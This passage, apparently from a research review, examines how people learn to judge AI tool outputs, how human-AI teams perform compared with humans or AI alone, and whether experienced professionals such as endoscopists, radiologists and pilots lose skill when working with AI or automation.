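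At these stakes, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per use, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents, although the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids partly reflect how well they expected to do that. Still, they seem to have underreacted to the errors.

Even a pattern that someone has learnt may not last, because developers keep changing their models. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but its users less accurate. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

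Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its user has learnt to recognise the other 20 and handle them herself. If she never makes a mistake on those 20, the pair score 100. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 errors but gets 10 cases wrong that the old version got right. The system's accuracy rises to 85. Its compatibility is 87.5%, because it is still right in 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right. The user goes on handling the old 20 herself and trusting the system on the rest, so she misses the 10 new errors and the pair's score drops to 90. She can recover by learning the new pattern of errors, but first she has to notice that it has changed.

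### How many mistakes does a user get to see?

When AI-written code crashes, the programmer knows within seconds, but a lawyer may not find out for months, or ever, that an AI-written memo misstates a ruling in confident prose. Kahneman and Klein blame this kind of uneven feedback for overconfidence in finance and psychotherapy, where people learn quickly how their short-term judgements turned out but learn hardly anything about their long-term ones.

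Users can also make their own feedback misleading, a little like the typhoid doctor. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd will find errors only among those. She will conclude that answers that look fine are correct, and because she doesn't check them, she won't discover any errors in them.

Managers find it even harder to acquire deployment judgement. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool every two years, its managers see five cases in a decade. The results of each purchase emerge slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed.

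Even an attentive user may see too few errors to learn from. Suppose she uses a tool 50 times a week for 50 weeks a year, and it is wrong 2% of the time. If *u* is the number of uses a year, *e* the error rate, *s* the share of errors she notices and *k* the number of different ways in which the tool fails, the number of examples she notices of each kind of failure is

*u* × *e* × *s* / *k*

That makes 2,500 uses and 50 errors a year. If the errors divide evenly into ten kinds and she notices half of them, she sees two or three examples of each kind a year. A better version that is wrong 0.2% of the time would make five errors a year, and she would notice one example of each kind every four years.

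| | Wrong 2% of the time | Wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 50 | 5 |
| Errors noticed | 25 | 2.5 |
| Noticed examples of each kind | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kinds of failure she never notices that year | about 1 in 10 | about 8 in 10 |

The last row assumes that errors turn up at random. Real errors probably don't divide evenly among the different kinds, which makes common failures easier to learn and rare ones harder. If half of the 50 errors were of a single kind, she would notice about a dozen of those and one or two of each other kind.

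Nobody knows how many examples people need to acquire this judgement. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either, and a person may remember a striking mistake after seeing it once. But a single example seldom shows which feature was the warning sign. If the tool misreads one table that was long, in French and full of merged cells, the user can't tell which of these to watch for next time.

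The user of a better tool therefore learns less about its failures. That needn't make her worse off. With the 2% tool, 25 errors a year get past her. With the 0.2% tool, only five would, even if she noticed none of them. She is worse off only if each remaining error does more than five times as much harm as those she missed before. That is possible in a hospital, since the errors that remain after a tool improves may be in unusual and serious cases, but one can't assume it.

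Updates leave her less time to learn how the tool fails. If the developer replaces the 2% version every six months, and each version fails in new ways, she notices about one example of each kind of failure before that version is replaced.

### How long does it take?

Rousse and Scapini propose three stages, loosely modelled on the Dreyfus stages, by which someone who already knows her field learns to work with AI. In the awakening stage, she realises that her intuition no longer fits the work and goes back to deliberating. Maya reached this stage when her managers asked for a system she had no idea how to build.

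Calibration is the long stretch of practice that follows. The learner tries the tool on low-stakes work, such as internal reports, and adopts the habits that Maya learned by trial and error. One of these is comparing notes with other users, which exposes each of them to more errors. Ten people who shared every error they noticed in the 0.2% tool would see 25 a year between them, as many as one person notices alone in the 2% tool.

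In reimagination, she asks whether the work should keep its present form. Rousse and Scapini give the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote an app that added pictures of the dishes to a restaurant menu. He then found that Google's Gemini model could do this directly, and decided that the app had no reason to exist. Calibration mostly trains output and task judgement, while reimagination is closer to deployment judgement.

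Rousse and Scapini propose the stages and illustrate them with cases, but don't test them or say how long each one takes. Maya, their main case, gets only as far as calibration. A test would have to check whether people who calibrate in this way catch more errors than people who have used the tool for as long without doing so.

The best-known estimate for other skills is that becoming a chess master takes a decade of serious play, or 10,000 hours. Kahneman and Klein add that most skills take less practice, and that talent makes some people learn much faster. These figures are relevant to how long it takes to learn a field. Someone who already knows the field might learn how a tool tends to behave much sooner, as Maya seems to have done, if the tool makes enough visible mistakes and stays the same for long enough.

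There is less evidence on how long it takes to become good at judging an AI tool. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists for ten months but could not show whether they got better at judging their software. Anthis and colleagues measured what people learned from ten examples. To answer the question properly, researchers would need to follow the same users for years, record the tool's known errors, and count how many each user caught as she gained experience. Such a study would be hard to finish because the developer would probably replace the tool first.

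## How well do people judge AI output, and do experts do it better?

Few long studies follow the same users, but researchers have run hundreds of short experiments on how people perform with an AI system's help. The most useful ones test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so that they can show whether the person's judgement added anything to what the AI could do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone.

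### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

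| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks had better results because the AI could do the routine parts and leave the person the parts that needed knowledge or taste. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the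 task in advance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers have both scores, so they know whether the person or the AI did better, but a manager would have to choose between them beforehand and might choose wrongly.

These experiments also predate today's models, and most used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant newer systems were easier to work with.

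A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests otherwise. It covers 420 papers, all on experiments with generative AI, and almost none of them were in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Many of the models tested are probably out of date, because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish.

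In the newer set of experiments, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the work, as the 2024 paper had suggested they might. But the experiments that split the work this way may differ from the rest in other ways too.

### Why does it matter who is stronger?

The 2024 results differ most between experiments in which the person was better at the task and those in which the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

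Assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's, we can roughly estimate how often they picked the right side when they and the AI disagreed. On hotel reviews, both would be right in 0.55 × 0.73, or 40% of cases, and exactly one would be right in 48%. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right side in about 60% of those disagreements. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have been right in 69% of them. On birds, the same calculation gives 86%, compared with 61% if people had always kept their own answer, so the bird-watchers apparently could tell good advice from bad.

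But strong performers can gain and weak ones lose even when both judge advice equally well. Two people might both keep a right answer nine times in ten when the AI contradicts it, and switch to the AI's right answer five times in ten when they are wrong. If the stronger person disagrees with the AI 30 times, and she is right in 20 cases and the AI in 10, she ends up right in 18 + 5, or 23, which beats both her own 20 and the AI's 10. If the weaker person is right in 10 cases and the AI in 20, he ends up right in 9 + 10, or 19, one fewer than the AI alone. Sticking with their own answers does less harm to the stronger person because the AI is right less often when she disagrees with it.

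### Catching errors that are easy to check

People judged AI output well in two of the 2026 experiments, and in both they had a good way to check it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of programs built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For one kind of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

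Teams were right on 42.8% of questions before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases they first had right, and missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped by a right AI answer.

These are very low error rates, but many of the decisions were easy. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had, and in those cases it took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Taking an AI answer requires less judgement when a team has no answer of its own than when it has to give up one it believes in. Quiz experts can probably also recognise many right answers that they couldn't recall.

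Teams did far worse when one AI repeated their own mistake, failing to take the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time. As we would expect from Goldman's guru example, agreement misled teams when it came from advisers that shared an error. Confidence scores helped little, since players who relied on them chose correctly only 52.3% of the time.

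The players also improved during sessions of about two hours. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the later rounds. Quiz play gives the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for developing skill. But each round had its own theme, so some of the improvement may be due to the questions.

Another part of the game tested task judgement. On questions where anyone could buzz in, a wrong buzz shut out the whole team, so players could mute an AI teammate in advance. Muting earned points for eight of the nine teams, but 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost points for the team.

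Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a more consequential kind of checking, the review of paperwork in debt lawsuits. When a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the company that sued if its paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to check seven of these requirements and gave half the students an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommended a verdict and cited the lines in the case file that supported it.

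Students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. Students alone were right 78% of the time about whether the filing proved the date of the last payment and met the time limit for suing, compared with 87% for the assistant alone and 88% for the two together. Students with the assistant scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences could be due to chance. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

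The citations presumably helped, because reading a quoted line takes seconds. The students also had ten minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the files average about four. Unaided judgement in so little time was easy to improve on. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented any ruling.

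### Judging advice that is hard to check

The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study had only the listing to judge from, and saw no outcome that would show whether they had judged it correctly. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they saw. GPT-5.1's advice was right 75% of the time, so every group would have done better by accepting all of it.

They overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions. On a yes-or-no question, overriding advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden advice is wrong. The advice they overrode was wrong about 32% of the time, barely more than the 25% for all the advice. So they had some sense of which advice was bad, but far too little to justify overriding it so often.

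Explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from about 70% to 75% and made no clear difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. When participants could see that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, they overrode wrong advice 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see this.

People's opinions of a tool can change separately from their use of it. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment with diagrams, participants' bids were much the same after easy and hard failures, but the easy ones did more to lower their ratings of how much AI would help their performance. Easy failures may have put off people who rarely follow news about AI, but the researchers found this only by searching through subgroups afterwards.

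### Do experts judge better, or only rely less?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

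| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though less among veterans. Veterans may not be better at spotting bad suggestions, because they could also show a smaller drop if they blindly followed fewer suggestions of either kind. Suppose a reader blindly follows a share *f* of the suggestions, good or bad, and otherwise relies on her own reading, which is right with probability *u*. She is then right in *f* + (1 − *f*)*u* of the cases with right suggestions and in (1 − *f*)*u* of those with wrong ones. The difference between the two columns is therefore *f*, which doesn't depend on how well she reads the cases herself.

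On this model, inexperienced readers blindly followed 60% of the suggestions and read 49% of the other images correctly, while very experienced readers blindly followed 37% and read 72% of the others correctly. These two differences, in reliance on the suggestions and in knowledge of mammograms, are enough to explain the whole pattern. But the pattern might also have arisen because very experienced readers could tell bad suggestions from good ones. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know what each radiologist would have said before seeing the suggestion.

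It made sense for the veterans to rely less on the suggestions, which were right on 28 of the 40 test images (70%). At the rates in the table, veterans would score about 71% on the 40 images and inexperienced readers about 62%. The inexperienced readers probably did better with the suggestions than without them, but they would have scored 70% by copying every one.

The damage may differ in size in hospitals, because the error rate was far higher than that of real systems and no patient's health depended on the ratings. People also tend to follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In another trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still misled by a chatbot's errors.

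Experts can also go wrong when the AI fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it reveals a different problem from Dratsch's, because a missing mark gives readers no reason to look again, while a wrong one at least gives them something to examine.

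Some experts respond to an imperfect tool by not using it. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. All had used software that marks possible polyps (small growths that can become cancerous) on the live video. Early-career doctors relied on it most and often responded to every alert, even for tiny polyps that might not matter. Mid-career doctors searched for polyps themselves and used the software as a second check, having learnt which alerts to ignore. Late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and mostly switched the software off. Some tried it again every few months and were still dissatisfied.

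The software does raise the false alarms that they complained of, 26 or 27 per examination in some studies, though most are very brief. But it also helps doctors find more adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra finds were small, and the trial didn't measure whether they prevented any cancers, so the late-career doctors may be right that they miss little of importance with the software off. But they can't easily tell, because they never see what it would have marked.

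Barkun and colleagues recorded what doctors said about the software, but not what the doctors found with or without it. The study included only 13 people, so the differences between career stages are only a pattern worth testing. They are consistent with the mammogram experiment, in which reliance fell with experience, but they don't show whether the doctors who relied less ignored the right alerts.

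The quiz tournament gives a better answer because Gor and colleagues did record first answers. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of middling ability were best at balancing the use of good advice with the rejection of bad advice, while one strong team turned down too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. There were only nine teams, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The car buyers who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice somewhat more often, but that would show better judgement only if they did not also override more of the right advice.

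Current evidence suggests that expertise protects people from bad AI advice mainly by giving them a good answer of their own. It has not been shown to make them better at telling when the AI is wrong. This difference becomes important as the tools improve, because an expert who relies on them less will do well only while she is more accurate than they are. After that, relying on them less will hurt her results unless she can tell which of their answers to reject.

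### When the AI outscores the doctors

In one trial, GPT-4 alone scored higher on written cases than doctors did, even when the doctors could use it. Goh and colleagues, whose trial Sánchez also appraises, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through complex cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

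If the doctors had adopted all of GPT-4's answers, they would presumably have scored much higher. They may have held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed good suggestions, which would be under-reliance, or they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never seen its best answers. Goh and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test either. The trial's six written cases are also very different from seeing patients in a clinic, where the doctor has to work out what to ask.

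Later trials of other ways of working had better results. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, tested a version of GPT customised to combine its own assessment of a case with the doctor's and comment on both. Doctors who got the AI's assessment first scored 9.9 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Because the trial compared the customised GPT with conventional resources and not with an ordinary chatbot, it can't show how much of the gain came from the design.

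*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, used simulated appointments instead of written cases. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations (65%), compared with 105 of 140 (75%) for doctors with an AI assistant. So doctors can benefit from an AI's diagnostic suggestions, and the result with GPT-4 does not always hold.

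The largest gains in real clinics have come in narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial tested the whole screening procedure, not how well readers judged individual marks. Results across radiology are less clear. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review that pooled 23 studies, found that doctors detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, but that the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

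Sánchez offers a possible reason for the difference between screening and diagnosis. A doctor can easily inspect a spot marked on an image, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the other experiments, in which law students with citations to follow caught most errors and car buyers without outside evidence caught few. Easy checking only helps with what the AI has pointed out, as the missed cancers in the eye-tracking study show.

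### Can people tell whether a tool helps them?

People may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

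The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers were experts on their own projects, so a lack of domain knowledge can't explain the mistake. A more likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Without that feedback, experience can't correct a mistaken impression of speed.

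The slowdown was measured in early 2025, among developers who knew their projects unusually well. METR began a second experiment later that year. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Online posts said the new experiment showed an 18% boost, but Bowley (2026) rejects that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*.

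The new data hint that developers know something about where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that is right, developers were better at judging which tasks AI would speed up than at estimating the total time it saved. But these estimates share the weaknesses of the data, one of which is hard to fix. Bowley explains that some developers had come to depend on AI so heavily that they refused to do the tasks without it. If the developers who gain most are the ones who refuse, the measured speed-up is too low, and nobody can see how well they would now work without AI.

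## Do experienced people lose their judgement when they work with AI?

The developers who refused to work without AI may have disliked working more slowly, or they may have become worse at working without it. The second would be deskilling, which means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. (Beginners who never had the skill are a separate case.) The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, where experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI than they had before they began using it for some of their patients. It is less clear whether they had lost any skill, because people can do worse without a tool for several reasons.

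### Three reasons for doing worse without the tool

Lack of practice is one reason experienced people may lose their judgement. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study that taught pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising when something was wrong.

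Another possible explanation is lower attention. A doctor who expects software to mark growths on the screen may search less thoroughly. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was on. Searching less thoroughly could become a habit that doctors keep when the software is off, even though it isn't a loss of skill.

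People can also lose motivation. Someone used to getting an answer in seconds may find the same task tedious without AI and give up sooner, even though she could still do it.

These explanations lead to different expectations about how quickly performance should fall and what should restore it.

| Cause | How fast unaided performance should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Over months or years, and sooner for remembering and planning than for handling controls | Retraining |
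| Lower attention | Within days or weeks, as a habit forms | Time without the tool, or a reminder to search |
| Weaker motivation | Within minutes | A reason to make the effort |

The causes can also reinforce one another. A doctor who pays less attention for years gets less practice at searching and could eventually lose that skill.

### What happened in the Polish clinics

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had the software, so the same doctors still did many without it. The researchers compared the unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

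Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the change is −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, the doctors found no adenoma or cancer where they would earlier have found one.

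The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

Other measures were less alarming. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients before the software arrived and 8 after. So they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in the study to be sure.

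### What else could explain the fall?

The study had no control group, such as similar clinics that didn't use AI during the same months. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. Sánchez mentions changes in the patients and the season, since the study compared roughly an autumn with a winter.

The mix of patients changed between the two periods, but one of the changes should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and men in this study had 1.78 times the odds of having an adenoma found.

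Unmeasured differences could have lowered the unaided rate. Zhou notes that the study does not make clear whether the later patients were assigned to unaided examinations at random. If staff sent higher-risk patients to the examinations with AI, the unaided rate would fall even if the doctors performed as well as before.

The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. That counts only the examinations in the study, so it may not reflect the doctors' whole workload. Withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor takes to inspect the bowel while drawing the camera out, could help show whether they were rushing, but Zhou says the study did not report it.

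Results with the software switched on add to the doubt. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734). Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which such software raised detection by about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. A similar improvement on the clinics' original 28.4% would have given about 34%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI, which would happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed. But doctors who had stopped searching carefully might also do worse in both kinds of examination, and the software may have been less useful in these clinics than in the trials.

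Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, thinks the low unaided rate may mean that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. Those trials compared AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones by doctors who may have been using AI regularly, which could have made their unaided work worse. In Poland, the rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance.

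Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. The number of examinations supports him, because the doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, 82% as many as in the first, and another 734 with the software. They still had plenty of practice, so if AI caused the fall, lower attention or motivation is a more likely reason than lost skill.

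Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes a similar suggestion from Budzyń and colleagues that continuous use of AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. With software watching for polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is off or wrong. The study did not record where the doctors directed their attention, so it can't show whether they reallocated it or just paid less.

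In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors start to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They also suggest that the loss in detection may be larger for sessile serrated lesions. These growths can also become cancerous, but the study's detection rate did not include them. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that this was possible but untested, and described their study as "hypothesis-generating."

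### Have later studies found the same thing?

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over a much longer period. The researchers followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without.

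They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls as results are better or worse than a target. A lasting change in a doctor's performance changes the direction or steepness of the plotted line. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived became better at unaided detection over the three years, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

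This is reassuring but not conclusive. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, points out that the research covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a small loss caused by the software.

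The adenoma detection rate could also stay steady while what doctors find changes. A letter on the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software. It attributes this to the software distracting doctors with tiny growths. But the matching may have missed differences between the two groups of patients, and a difference between rooms doesn't show that anyone's skill changed.

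A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing whether a loss persists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

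The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. From start to end, the rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but once they worked without it again, their performance was not clearly different from before.

| Study | When researchers measured unaided work | Change in unaided detection |
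|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | In the same three months as AI-assisted work | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | During three years alongside AI-assisted work | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After the software had gone | 28.3% to 27.2%, possibly chance |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary. Doctors might search less carefully while switching between examinations with and without AI, then recover once the software is gone. That would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups.

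The Norwegian results could also mean that the doctors' unaided performance never fell. The trial had no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so it can't show whether performance fell and then recovered. The software didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, perhaps because they took little notice of its marks. If so, they had little reason to get worse without it.

The trial also can't rule out a fairly large loss. The odds ratio comparing experienced doctors' unaided work after using the software with their work before it was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). With a starting figure of 28.3%, that interval is compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. It also overlaps the interval from Poland. To find out whether an effect comes and goes, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI before, during and after a period of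 using it, and compare them with doctors who never had it.

### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores and follows the route.

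The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up. They flew only the arrival both by hand and on autopilot, and during it they almost never left the assigned course. They strayed from 19% of assigned speeds by hand and 8% with the autopilot, and from 10% of assigned heights by hand and 2% with the autopilot. These differences could be due to chance, and Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying as rusty, with few serious errors. Only two pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is the display that shows which control movements to make.

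Navigation without the computer was much worse. The pilots had to use older radio beacons, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which they had to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height. Fifteen had tuned the first beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. All had learnt this kind of navigation in training but no longer practised it.

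The pattern is the same as in the 1971 study, except that these pilots had not stopped flying, averaging 623 hours in the previous year. Casner and colleagues had expected pilots could keep their navigation skills by following what the computer did, so they asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors.

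So the skill may depend on whether a pilot follows along. But an easily distracted pilot would probably report more stray thoughts and make more mistakes even if automation had never affected his skill. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants appeared to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American.

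A lack of practice explains the accounting case better than it explains the Polish results, because the accounting system had done those tasks for years, while a doctor using polyp software still steers the camera and looks at the bowel. By the same reasoning, a radiologist should keep more of her skill if her software marks suspicious spots on every film than if it reports the normal films by itself. In the second case, she would see few normal films and might eventually find it harder to recognise an unusual but healthy lung.

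### Can ten minutes with a chatbot make people give up?

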